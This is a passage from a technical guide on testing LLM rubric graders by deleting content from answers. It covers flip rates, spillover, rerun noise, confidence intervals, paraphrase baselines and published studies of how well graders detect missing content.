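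A verdict-change matrix separates the two groups. Each row is a criterion whose content the tester removed, and each column is a criterion the grader judged. In this invented example, each cell shows how many of 40 verdicts changed from met to not met.

| Removed ↓ Judged → | Elevation | Ice | Warning signs | Heat | Plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 36 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ice | 2 | 22 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
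| Warning signs | 0 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Heat | 0 | 4 | 0 | 34 | 1 |
| Plain language | 2 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 28 |

The ice row covers the 40 answers that lost their advice on ice. The grader took away the point for ice in 22 of them, so 18 answers kept a point they no longer deserved. It also took away the point for elevation twice, for warning signs once, for heat five times and for plain language once, although the text on those subjects had not changed.

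The ice column shows how often the ice verdict changed after each removal. Removing the heat advice changed the ice verdict four times, and removing the ice advice changed the heat verdict five times, so this grader may be treating hot and cold as one subject.

A perfect grader would have 40 in every cell on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and 0 everywhere else. The impression grader described earlier would have 0 in every cell. A grader that marked answers down for looking incomplete would have high numbers across every row. In the bottom row, some of the seven changes to the warning-sign verdict may reflect fair objections to the rewritten text.

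Most of these errors would not show up in the total score. The grader deducted 182 points over the 200 edited answers, or 0.91 per answer, and a perfect grader would have deducted exactly 1. The totals look nearly right even though a quarter of the target verdicts are wrong, because the 32 points wrongly deducted offset most of the 50 wrongly kept.

### The formulas

The grader also marks the 40 unedited answers five more times, giving 1,000 verdicts, of which 10 differ from the originals. Another 1,000 verdicts come from 200 control edits, one matched to each ablation. Of these, 30 differ from the originals, including six on the criterion that the matching ablation targeted.

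| Measure | Formula | Ankle data |
|---|---|---|
| Target flip rate | target verdicts that change from met to not met ÷ valid ablations | 150 ÷ 200 = 75% |
| Retained credit | target verdicts that stay at met ÷ valid ablations | 50 ÷ 200 = 25% |
| Spillover | off-target verdicts that change without justification ÷ off-target verdicts that should stay the same | 32 ÷ 800 = 4% |
| Rerun noise | verdicts that change on regrading ÷ verdicts regraded | 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1% |
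| Net effect on the target | target flip rate − share of the same verdicts that change after control edits | 75% − 3% = 72 points |

The first two measures always add up to 100%. They count only cases where the grader passed the criterion before the edit and experts confirmed that the edit is valid. The tester should report how many answer-criterion pairs were excluded because the grader failed them before the edit. A harsh grader could reject half of all correct answers and still have a perfect target flip rate on the rest.

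The experts' check of the off-target criteria matters a good deal for measuring spillover in real rubrics. Skalnes and colleagues edited HealthBench answers to fail one expert criterion that the answers had originally passed. In 53% of cases, at least one other criterion in the same rubric also failed. Some criteria overlap, so many of those additional failures may have been correct.

Spillover should also count changes in both directions. Every verdict in the ankle data starts at met, but in practice an edit can also lead the grader to award a point it had withheld. Skalnes and colleagues instead measure the net number of criteria that move in the intended direction, divided by the number that could have moved. This suits their purpose of comparing two rubrics, but in a test of a grader, a net count would let one point wrongly lost cancel out another wrongly gained.

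Researchers define rerun noise in several ways, so their figures are not interchangeable. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* has the grader judge each answer-criterion pair five times with the same settings. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measures the share of runs that go against the majority. If a grader marks a criterion as met in 90% of runs, that share is 10%, but two runs chosen at random differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time.

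Noise varies widely between tasks. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two strong answers, 50 times for each of 29 tasks, and on average 13.6% of the choices went against the majority. Verdicts on single criteria can be far more stable. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 30 answers about codebases five times, and all five runs agreed on 99.2% of 510 verdicts.

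Selecting pairs that the grader passed includes some that passed by chance. If the grader marks a borderline answer as met only half the time, a rerun will change about half of those verdicts without any edit. The tester should therefore select pairs using one grading and measure rerun noise on new gradings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses a similar check, called a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model and should find no difference. The equivalent in an ablation test is to send unedited copies through the whole procedure as if they were edited answers.

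### How precise is the 75%?

With 150 flips in 200 pairs, the rate is 75%, but another 200 pairs would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a proportion p from n pairs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here they are about 69% and 80%. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same result for these numbers but is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For 20 flips in 20 pairs, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 20 pairs are too few to rule out a lower rate. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that Wilson intervals perform well on small evaluations, while intervals based on the normal approximation do not.

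Neither formula accounts for bad edits. Suppose the blind check finds that 10 of the 50 non-flips came from edits that left the required content in the answer. Removing those pairs raises the rate to 150 of 190, or 79%, with an interval of about 73% to 84%. The effect on one criterion can be larger. If eight of the ten were in the ice row, the rate for ice would rise from 22 of 40 (55%) to 22 of 32 (69%).

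The checker has to examine the 150 flips as well as the apparent failures, because checking the failures alone can only raise the rate. If six of the flips had also come from edits that left the content in, the grader would have wrongly taken away credit in those six cases, and the rate would be 144 of 184, or 78%.

Using a language model as the checker adds another source of error. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that significance tests on a model's raw judgments produce too many false positives, even when the model agrees well with people. Prediction-powered inference addresses this by using human labels on a small random sample to estimate the model's bias, then correcting the final figure and its confidence interval. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels for this correction. The grader's own verdicts don't need it, because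 they are what the test measures, not a substitute for human judgment.

### Several pairs from one answer

The Wilson interval assumes that the 200 pairs are independent, but they come from only 40 answers. If an answer is unusually well written, the grader may keep giving it credit whatever the tester removes. At the extreme, a grader might flip all five target verdicts on 30 answers and none on the other 10. The total is still 150 of 200, but the tester effectively has only 40 independent observations. The interval for 30 of 40 runs from 60% to 86%.

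Real data usually fall somewhere between that case and full independence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the standard error that adjusts for how similar the results within each group are. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, this adjustment raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

Resampling by answer achieves the same thing without a formula:

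1. Draw 40 answers at random from the 40, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all five pairs from every answer drawn, and calculate the target flip rate.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
4. Use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those rates as the limits of the interval.

This bootstrap resamples whole answers. If all five verdicts on an answer tend to flip together, they also enter or leave the sample together, which correctly widens the interval. The same resamples can be used for spillover, where a single edit produces four off-target verdicts. Skalnes and colleagues resampled their 105 HealthBench questions in this way. Kaplan asked each question in six wordings and resampled whole questions. An ablation test with several answers to each question should also resample whole questions, because those answers share a rubric.

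Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items because they are often miscalibrated. With five ablations in each of 40 answers, resampling the answers is better than treating the 200 pairs as independent, but the interval may still be inaccurate. A tester limited to 200 ablations would do better to make one in each of 200 answers. The pairs are then much closer to independent, and the Wilson interval is a reasonable choice.

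### Majority votes and repeated gradings

Some testers grade each answer several times and take the majority verdict. Skalnes and colleagues use three gradings. Yagubyan found that an average of 11 runs were needed for the majority verdict to match the verdict from all 50 runs with 95% probability, and 15 runs on the noisiest questions. Peng and colleagues found that majority voting consistently improves the checking of rubric criteria, but with diminishing returns.

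Voting also changes what the target flip rate measures. Suppose the 200 pairs consist of 140 clear-cut ones, where the grader returns "not met" in 90% of gradings after the edit, and 60 doubtful ones, where it does so in 40%. The expected results are:

| Gradings per edited answer | Flips in 140 clear-cut pairs | Flips in 60 doubtful pairs | Target flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126.0 | 24.0 | 75.0% |
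| 3 | 136.1 | 21.1 | 78.6% |
| 11 | 140.0 | 14.8 | 77.4% |
| Very many | 140.0 | 0.0 | 70.0% |

A majority vote over repeated calls removes occasional mistakes, but it makes a mistake more consistent if the grader makes it more than half the time. In the doubtful pairs, the grader wrongly keeps the credit on 60% of calls, so with enough votes the majority verdict will almost always be wrong. As votes are added, the rate first rises and then falls, although the grader's behavior on a single call stays the same. The tester should therefore use the same number of votes as the people who will rely on the grader, and report that number.

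If the aim is only to reduce noise, averaging is better. The tester grades each edited answer several times and records the share of "not met" verdicts, which narrows the interval and leaves the expected rate at 75%. In a worked example by Miller, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from which questions are in the sample. Each average still counts as one observation, so grading 200 edited answers five times each gives 200 pairs, not 1,000.

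Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, made Yagubyan's graders more consistent, but some inconsistency remained even at zero. Miller advises against lowering it because doing so changes the behavior under study. A grader that returns "met" 60% of the time at a higher temperature may return it every time at zero, which makes a doubtful verdict look certain.

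### How many pairs does it take to tell 90% from 95%?

A grader with a target flip rate of 95% gives retained credit half as often as one with 90%, so the difference is worth detecting. It also takes more pairs than most people would guess. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two graders tested on separate sets of pairs, the number of pairs each needs is about:

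n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05] ÷ (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 430

*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, includes a calculator for this kind of problem. Testing both graders on the same pairs is cheaper, because a pair that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Only the pairs on which they disagree separate them. If d is the share of such pairs, Miller's formula for paired comparisons becomes:

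n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − 0.05²) ÷ 0.05²

If the graders disagree on 8% of pairs, comparing them requires about 245 pairs. Showing that a single grader with a true rate of 95% exceeds a fixed standard of 90% requires about 240.

These figures assume one pair per answer. If each answer supplies m pairs whose results have a correlation of ρ, a common approximation is to multiply the number of pairs needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five pairs per answer and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so a test that needed 245 pairs would need about 540, drawn from 108 answers.

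More pairs make the result more precise for one grader (one model with one prompt and one set of settings), but they don't show how another grader would do. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), when language models score a benchmark, disagreement between judges adds an error that collecting more items cannot reduce. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated that standard errors in two applications were 53% to 70% too small when they ignored variation from sources such as the choice of model and the wording of the prompt. The prompt alone can matter, since a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority choice in 25% of the cases that Yagubyan tested. To claim that graders in general check for the ice, a tester would have to run several models and prompts.

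### Why rerun noise is not enough of a baseline

*Compared to What?* argues against attributing all verdict changes above the rerun rate to the missing content. Every edit to a text also changes its wording, and language models respond to wording. If verdicts change on 1% of reruns and 4% of off-target verdicts change after an ablation, some or all of the other 3 points could be a response to the changed wording. Rerunning an unchanged text doesn't measure that response, so the paper uses size-matched paraphrases.

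The paper's first experiment used 919 medical exam questions on which the patient's gender should make no difference. Swapping all the gender terms changed a small DeepSeek model's answer in 14.9% of cases, and paraphrasing one sentence, with the same share of tokens changed, did so in 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% is not clear evidence of gender bias. A larger model changed its answers less often, in 7.4% of cases for gender swaps and 6.0% for paraphrases. That difference was significant, but at 1.4 percentage points it was much smaller than the raw 7.4%.

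The study's MedPerturb analysis covered 100 medical cases, each with three yes-or-no questions about what the patient should do. The researchers made four kinds of edit (swapping gender, removing gender, adding uncertain language and adding colorful language) and tested two Llama models on five measures. Only a few effects were distinguishable from those of paraphrasing, and all of them came from adding colorful language when testing the smaller model.

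A separate analysis used variation between reruns of the same prompt as the baseline, instead of paraphrases. The researchers sampled 10 answers to every prompt and checked whether an edit changed the answers more than rerunning did. It did in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but 12 of those 14 showed no significant effect against paraphrases. The baseline may not explain the whole drop, because the two analyses used different statistics and the paraphrase test was more demanding in other ways. Still, a tester who had only rerun the prompts would have reported many effects that a paraphrase could also have produced.

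The method can detect large effects. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the smaller model's answer changed in 87% of cases, 84 points more than with paraphrases. A target verdict in an ablation test resembles that question, because the edit removes exactly what the grader is supposed to look for. In the ankle data, subtracting the effect of the control edits lowers the effect on target verdicts only from 75 to 72 points.

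Subtracting the 3% of off-target verdicts that change after control edits reduces spillover from 4% to 1 percentage point. Most of the apparent spillover was therefore a general sensitivity to editing. That sensitivity is still a fault in the grader, but it is unrelated to the missing content, and a tester who blamed confusion between criteria would be fixing the wrong problem.

The cells of the matrix need the same caution. The heat verdict changed in 5 of the 40 answers that lost their ice advice, or 12.5%, but the Wilson interval runs from about 5% to 26%. There are also 20 off-target cells, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag one on average even if no cell had a real effect. *Compared to What?* handles this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.25% for each of the 20 cells. A tester who suspects that the grader confuses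 ice with heat should collect more answers for those two cells.

To compare ablations with control edits, the tester can again resample by answer, keeping each answer's ablations and controls together. The paper resamples its cases the same way, because drawing separately would lose the pairing and make the difference look less certain than it is.

Paraphrases are an imperfect baseline because they can change the meaning slightly, especially in medical text, which makes the baseline too high and can hide a real effect. They are also hard to match in size to large edits. For edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the intended size, and the rest changed too little. Control edits that delete a spare sentence, like the one added to the ankle answer, avoid the problem.

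### Comprehensiveness: the same idea in explanation research

A flip rate records only whether a verdict changed between met and not met. If removing the ice advice lowers the grader's probability of "met" from 0.98 to 0.55, the verdict stays the same, even though the grader responded to the edit. A much smaller drop, from 0.52 to 0.48, counts as a flip. *Compared to What?* found in simulations that measures based on probabilities detect effects that flip rates miss.

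Researchers who study how models explain their decisions have used such a measure for years. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven data sets in which people marked the text that supports each answer, call it comprehensiveness. For an input x, a supporting passage r and the model's original answer j, it is the fall in the probability of that answer when the passage is removed:

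comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

In the first ankle example, the drop in confidence when the passage is removed is 0.98 − 0.55 = 0.43. A high value means the passage influenced the answer. A negative value means the model became more confident without the passage, which would be odd if the passage were the reason for its answer.

A companion measure, sufficiency, keeps only the passage and removes everything else:

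sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

If the grader is given only the sentence about ice and its probability of "met" is 0.97, sufficiency is 0.98 − 0.97 = 0.01. A value near zero means that the passage is enough on its own. Sufficiency is a useful addition to an ablation test because a grader that marks the criterion as met only when the rest of a good answer is present is probably relying on more than the sentence about ice.

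DeYoung and colleagues also needed a baseline, since removing any text can make a model less confident. They compared removing the words an explanation method had selected with removing random words, which is equivalent to a control edit, and averaged over several amounts of text. On film reviews, removing the words picked by LIME, a common explanation method, lowered the probability by 0.187 on average, while removing random words lowered it by 0.058.

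DeYoung and colleagues use comprehensiveness to test whether an explanation identifies the text that a model used, so a low score counts against the explanation. In an ablation test, a low score counts against the grader, because experts have already established which text should matter. Comprehensiveness also covers only one output, so it corresponds to the diagonal of the matrix and has no equivalent of spillover.

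Many graders don't provide the probabilities these formulas need. Some companies don't release them, and when a grader writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning may already determine the verdict, so the probability of whichever verdict it gives can be close to 1. A slower substitute is to grade each version several times and compare how often the grader returns "met". If it does so in 10 of 10 gradings of the full answer and 4 of 10 after the ablation, the estimated fall is 0.6, though 10 gradings of each version give only a rough estimate.

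## How often does the verdict flip when the content is gone?

Most experiments that edit an answer and regrade it do not report a target flip rate. Some delete the content behind a whole group of criteria, some compare two answers written separately, and some record only the total score. The results range from graders that withdraw about two thirds of the credit to one that performs barely better than chance. Much of that range comes from the grader's age and the kind of edit.

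### Deleting every passage on one question

Wang and colleagues come closest to a pure ablation with current graders. Their financial benchmark, *RubricAtlas*, groups its criteria under analytical questions. One question for oil and gas producers asks which verifiable capabilities give the firm an advantage over comparable firms, and whether that advantage can last. Its nine criteria include naming the other firms and giving comparable figures for them. A question's score, from 0 to 1, is roughly the share of its criteria that a report meets.

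The researchers took 30 AI-written reports, deleted every passage that answered one question, and had two graders mark each shortened report from scratch. They had picked the questions before finalising the rubric, and the final rubric included 27 of the 30 questions.

| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Target question, before deletion | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Target question, after deletion | 0.21 | 0.19 |
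| Target questions whose score fell | 20 of 27 | 22 of 27 |
| Median relative fall | 71% | 83% |
| Questions sharing no deleted passage: average change | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| Average change when regrading unedited reports | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Questions sharing a deleted passage: average loss | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Average loss on such questions when regrading unedited reports | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The questions that did not rely on any deleted passage serve as a control. A grader that marked the shortened reports down for being short or patchy would have lowered the scores on these questions too, but they changed only about as much as they do when an unchanged report is graded again. The loss was concentrated in the questions whose content was missing, a pattern that a grader scoring on overall impression could not produce.

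Losses on questions that shared a deleted passage are harder to interpret. Some of the loss is correct, since a paragraph comparing a producer with its rivals may also answer a question about costs. Some is unrelated to the edit, because these questions lose 0.11 with one grader and 0.08 with the other on regrading alone. Subtracting that leaves 0.08 and 0.11 respectively, and an average can't show how much of this remainder the deletions justified.

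About a third of the credit on the target questions survived with both graders. That may be retained credit, or it may be legitimate. These graders first pick out the passages relevant to each question, a program copies them word for word, and the grader then judges the criteria from the copies. With the best passages gone, the grader may have picked passages it had passed over in the first run, and some of these may meet some of the criteria. The grader has to cite a passage for every "met" verdict, so checking the citations could show which explanation is right in each case.

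The test differs from a pure ablation mainly in that it measures scores for whole questions rather than verdicts on single criteria. A question in *RubricAtlas* has about nine criteria on average, so a fall in score from 0.64 to 0.21 does not show which verdicts changed. Questions that already scored zero could not fall, which may explain some of the seven that did not fall with DeepSeek's model and the five with OpenAI's. The sample is also small, so the 95% intervals for the share of questions that fell are wide, from 55% to 87% for DeepSeek's model and from 63% to 92% for OpenAI's. Because these graders judge from selected passages, the result may not carry over to a HealthBench grader, which is given the whole answer for every criterion.

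### Answers written to pass and answers written to fail

Bagaria and colleagues also tested single criteria, but with much cruder edits. They drew 500 HealthBench conversations with one criterion each, and for each conversation had Mistral-7B write one answer meant to meet the criterion and one meant to fail it. They inspected the pairs by hand and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct grade both answers. The verdict changed as intended in only 37.7% of the 493 valid pairs.

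| Verdict on the answer meant to pass | Verdict on the answer meant to fail | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Not met | 186 (37.7%) |
| Met | Met | 107 (21.7%) |
| Not met | Not met | 112 (22.7%) |
| Not met | Met | 88 (17.8%) |

The 37.7% is the share of all pairs that showed the intended reversal. The target flip rate is higher because an ablation test starts only from answers that the grader has marked as met. Of the 293 such answers here, the verdict flipped in 186, or 63%. A grader that tossed a coin for every answer would produce the intended reversal in 25% of all pairs and have a target flip rate of 50%. Qwen did better than chance on both measures, but not by much. It returned "met" for 59% of the answers meant to pass and for 40% of those meant to fail.

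We can't generalize from these figures to current graders, because Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024. If the intended labels are right, its balanced accuracy here is about 60%, while the best graders that Peng and colleagues tested on unedited answers in 2026 reached 89% to 95%. That gap is very large, even though the two sets of cases differ.

The pairs are also a problem because Mistral wrote two separate answers for each, which can differ in length, tone and many facts. When the verdict stays the same, the grader may have missed the intended difference, or Mistral may have failed to produce it. The 88 pairs whose verdicts moved the wrong way make the second explanation plausible for at least some cases. HealthBench includes criteria that describe faults, such as recommending a double dose of warfarin, and a small model told to "satisfy" one of these could easily write the safe answer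 instead. The models also ran at a temperature of 1.0, and without a rerun rate nobody can tell how many of the flips in either direction were noise.

The result still gives anyone who saves money by grading with a small open model a reason to test that model, but they can't assume the same figure applies to it.

### Changing the criterion instead of the answer

A tester can avoid editing the answer by reversing the criterion. When Bagaria and colleagues did this, the verdict changed for 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of LLaMA's. These results look even worse than those from their test with paired answers, but the full breakdown points to a different fault. The grader marked both the criterion and its opposite as "not met" in 82.4% of the Gemma pairs and 64.7% of the LLaMA pairs, and marked both as "met" in only 0.8% and 3.1%.

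So this grader mostly returned "not met", the opposite of retaining credit. Of the Gemma pairs, 168 changed verdict, 125 in one direction and 43 in the other, so the grader withdrew at least 43 (84%) of the 51 "met" verdicts it had given to the original criteria. The same calculation for LLaMA gives at least 69%. These rates are not evidence that the grader works well, because a grader that returns "not met" for nearly everything will also withdraw most of its few "met" verdicts.

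They also found that a classifier could predict the verdicts from the wording of the criterion alone, but that skew makes the result less impressive. Always guessing the more common verdict would have been right 89.4% of the time for Gemma's answers and 88.1% for LLaMA's, which is better than the classifier's plain accuracy on either. The wording helped only on balanced accuracy, which counts the two verdicts equally. Bagaria and colleagues saw a similar pattern on ResearchRubrics, so it is not limited to medicine. The paired answers are better evidence that the grader was neglecting the text, because the criterion is the same for both answers and its difficulty cannot explain the verdicts.

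In *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*, Uyar ran a more tightly controlled version in which the grader chooses between two short biographies of the same person. Both are two sentences long and true, but they differ in one fact, such as whether the person worked in happiness research or in management. The original rubric gives more weight to one of these facts, which decides the winner, and the reversed rubric gives more weight to the other. Two paraphrases of the original rubric serve as control edits, because they should leave the winner unchanged.

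Across 600 such sets, Qwen2.5-14B chose correctly under the original rubric 78.3% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B 72.7%. Of the sets each model got right, Qwen followed the reversal in 74.0% and Llama in 42.9%. Qwen stayed correct under both paraphrases in 89.6% and Llama in 77.5%. Both models were therefore worse at responding to a change of meaning than at ignoring a change of wording. On a second task, where the criterion was an answer key and the reversal swapped in a different answer, Qwen followed the reversal in 98.5% of cases and Llama in 97.2%. The models seem to follow reversals less reliably when they have to use the criterion to make a close decision.

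In 94.4% of comparisons, Llama's choice depended on which biography came first. A checklist grader reads only one answer, so little of this failure would carry over to it. Qwen's failure is more relevant. Even among sets where order made no difference, its accuracy on the original rubric was 21.7 percentage points higher than the share of sets in which it got all four versions right. Both models are small and date from 2024, so Uyar's numbers have the same limit as Bagaria and colleagues'.

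A grader can also pass a reversal test and still give retained credit. The ankle grader might distinguish "tells the reader to ice the ankle" from "tells the reader not to ice the ankle" but still assume that any sensible answer about a sprain includes ice.

### Random damage and total scores

In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu damaged increasing shares of answers and measured the change in score. They used HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of general user requests, and three kinds of damage: negating sentences, deleting parts at random, and adding irrelevant text. Negation lowered scores with a slope of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench, which presumably means that negating half of the sentences lowers the score by about 0.19 and 0.28 respectively. A loss of that size is much more serious for an answer that started at 0.4 than for one that started at 0.9.

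These slopes show that the graders respond to reversed meaning and so aren't only matching keywords. They don't show that the right criteria failed, since a total can fall by the right amount even when the individual verdicts are wrong. Deleting a random sentence from the ankle answer with its spare sentence should lower the total by 0.8 points on average, because four of the five sentences each carry the content for one criterion. A grader that deducted each of those points under the plain-language criterion instead would produce the same average. An impression grader that scores in proportion to quality could also produce a smooth decline, because each reversed sentence makes the answer worse.

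Random damage has a similar weakness because nobody has worked out which criteria each edit should affect, so there is no correct slope to compare the result with. For example, if half of an answer is padding, a perfect grader's score falls half as fast as it would without padding. Negation adds another complication on HealthBench, because reversing a sentence can trigger a penalty as well as remove credit.

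How to interpret the result for irrelevant text depends on what the rubric is for. Sharma and colleagues often had to alter more than 35% of sentences with irrelevant text before the score dropped by a quarter, and the lay summary of *RubricRobustness* treats this as a blind spot. Wang and colleagues consider it a good sign when padding has no detectable effect. In an ablation test, adding text without removing any is a control edit, so criteria about content should stay at "met". A drop of a quarter would be too large unless the rubric also asks for a concise or relevant answer.

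### Can a model notice what is missing?

To withdraw credit, a grader has to conclude that something is absent. There is good evidence that language models are worse at this than at judging what is present. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with some elements removed, usually about a tenth, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The researchers scored the lists by F1, which penalizes both overlooking missing elements and listing ones that are still there.

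The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 69.6%. No model scored above 40% on code. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead of removing original ones, the three models tested this way scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code. Models also did worse when fewer elements were missing, which is a bad sign for a test that removes one thing at a time.

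Fu and colleagues suggest that these models miss deleted lines because attention, the mechanism that relates one piece of text to another, has nothing to act on where a line is gone. In support, they found that performance rose by 35.7% on average when they put a placeholder wherever they had removed a line.

These models are all from 2025 or earlier, but *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) suggests that the difficulty has not simply gone away with scale. It tested models as reviewers of answer keys (lists of acceptable answers). Reviewers with 7 to 14 billion parameters recovered only 10% to 15% of the missing answers, even though they added about one unneeded answer per item to already complete lists. They were six to seven times better at catching the opposite error, an answer that should not be on the list. For GPT-5.1 the ratio was only about 1.4 to 1.5, but the paper attributes the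 smaller gap to a greater willingness to add answers, not to a better ability to find the missing ones.

A checklist grader has an easier job than any of these models because the criterion tells it what to look for. In the ankle example, the criterion mentions ice, so the grader only has to look for that advice and recognize that it is missing. The criterion works much like Fu and colleagues' placeholder, so these results probably overstate how often a checklist grader would miss a deletion.

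### Deletion compared with corruption

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, provide the best comparison of how a recent grader handles deleted and corrupted content. They tested whether graders can catch errors in the clinical notes that AI scribes write from consultations. They corrected reference notes against the transcripts, then made 293 copies with one fact deleted, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, and 202 copies with one fact added or altered. GPT-5.4 graded each damaged copy and the intact note it came from. Their main measure is the share of pairs in which the damaged note scores lower than the intact one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

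| How GPT-5.4 graded the note | Fact deleted | Fact added or altered |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score, best of eight designs | 0.634 | 0.939 |
| Checklist of about 25 items, written from the transcript | 0.647 | 0.744 |
| List of about 62 facts, each checked against the note | 0.817 | 0.665 |
| Audited list of about 38 facts, each checked against the note | 0.795 | 0.661 |

Overall scores detect corruptions very well but deletions poorly. The paper's eight overall designs scored 0.50 to 0.63 on deletions, but four of them told the grader to check only whether the note's contents were true, so the grader was right to ignore a missing allergy. The other four also asked about completeness, and they still scored 0.539 to 0.634 on deletions, compared with 0.792 to 0.939 on corruptions. The same gap appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro did the grading.

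Checking the note for one named fact at a time is much closer to what a rubric grader does, and it reverses the pattern. This does not show that such checks handle corruption badly, because 95 of the 202 corrupted notes had an invented fact added, and a list of true facts has no item covering an invention. The other 107 had a fact altered, like changing the icing time to 45 to 60 minutes. The audited version's results are separated by type of corruption only for a smaller held-out set, where it scored 0.700 on ten altered notes and 0.300 on ten notes with additions. It scored 0.863 on that set when a fact had been completely removed, but ten pairs are far too few to say that a checklist grader detects deletion more easily than corruption.

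The 25-item checklist did barely better than the overall score on deletions. One likely reason is that a model wrote the checklist from the transcript, and a short list can easily leave out whichever fact the researchers later deleted. An ablation test avoids this problem because the tester chooses the criterion before deleting any content.

The researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note 126 times, and a panel of models accepted only 71 of the results. In most of the others, either the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. If a tester had skipped the panel's check and all 55 rejected notes still contained the fact, a perfect grader would have had a target flip rate of only 56%.

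Fox and colleagues deliberately kept 57 deletions where the note still fully states the deleted fact elsewhere, and almost every method performed at chance on them. They argue that this is still a failure, because the surviving mention usually sits under a different heading, where a reader may not look for it. That is a fair point about clinical notes, but if a criterion only requires the note to record an allergy, a note that records it anywhere still meets the criterion. An ablation test would therefore discard those edits as invalid.

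The overall share of facts found can drop because the grader changes its verdict on an unrelated fact, so a paired score of 0.8 is not the same as a flip rate of 80%. A stricter rule flags a note only if the grader judges a critical fact to be absent. Under this rule, the audited version flagged 60 of the 151 notes that had lost a critical fact and 3 of the 112 intact ones. The 91 misses include cases where the fact was never on the grader's list, was rated less than critical, or was still stated elsewhere in the note. In an unknown share of the rest, the grader gave credit for a fact that was no longer there.

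Several features of the study could affect these numbers. The overall designs ran with GPT-5.4's reasoning turned off, and setting it to high raised one of them from 0.570 to 0.670 on the held-out deletions. The corrupted notes came from an earlier round of construction than most of the deletions. The researchers also sell evaluation tools and designed the fact-checking pipeline they recommend, although the 62-fact version uses different prompts and did about as well. They have released the individual verdicts, so anyone could use those on the deleted facts to calculate something much closer to a target flip rate.

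## Do the other verdicts stay put?

In the invented matrix for the ankle answers, the grader took away the point for avoiding heat in 5 of the 40 answers whose ice advice had been removed. These changes could be spillover, but the count doesn't show what caused them or whether they were errors. An off-target verdict can change for four reasons, and in two of those cases the new verdict is correct.

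### Four reasons a verdict can move

The edit may have removed too much. For example, if one sentence meets two criteria and the editor deletes all of it, the grader should change both verdicts. A word-by-word comparison of the two versions shows what else was removed, and the tester then repairs or discards the edit.

The criteria may be dependent, meaning that an answer failing one should also fail another or get less credit on it. None of the five ankle criteria depends on another. But suppose a sixth required the answer to say when to stop icing early, and the answer met it with "Stop sooner if your skin turns white." Deleting the ice sentence leaves those words untouched, but the reader no longer knows what to stop. The word-by-word comparison doesn't detect this problem, so the tester needs experts to judge the edited answer on every criterion.

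The grader's general impression of the answer may have fallen. A gap makes an answer slightly worse, and a grader that judges partly by overall quality may mark down the wrong criterion. To check for this, the tester can lower the quality without touching any criterion, for example by adding "An infection causes most sprains." That sentence is false, but it is in plain language and has nothing to do with elevation, ice, warning signs or heat. A true sentence of the same length in the same place serves as the control. If the heat verdict changes after the false sentence but not after the true one, the lower general impression is the likely cause.

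The last reason is rerun noise. The tester should regrade both the original and the edited answer, because the edit may have turned a clear case into a borderline one. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) renumbers the levels of a rating scale without changing their meaning. To account for this noise, it compares each result with a second identical pass by the same grader and ignores drops in agreement of 0.02 or less.

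| Cause | Check that isolates it | What the changed verdict means |
|---|---|---|
| The edit removed other content | Compare the two versions word by word | The grader is right and the edit is invalid |
| The criteria are dependent | Have experts judge the edited answer on every criterion | The grader is right |
| The general impression fell | Lower the quality without touching any criterion | The grader is wrong |
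| Rerun noise | Regrade both versions several times | The verdict is unstable |

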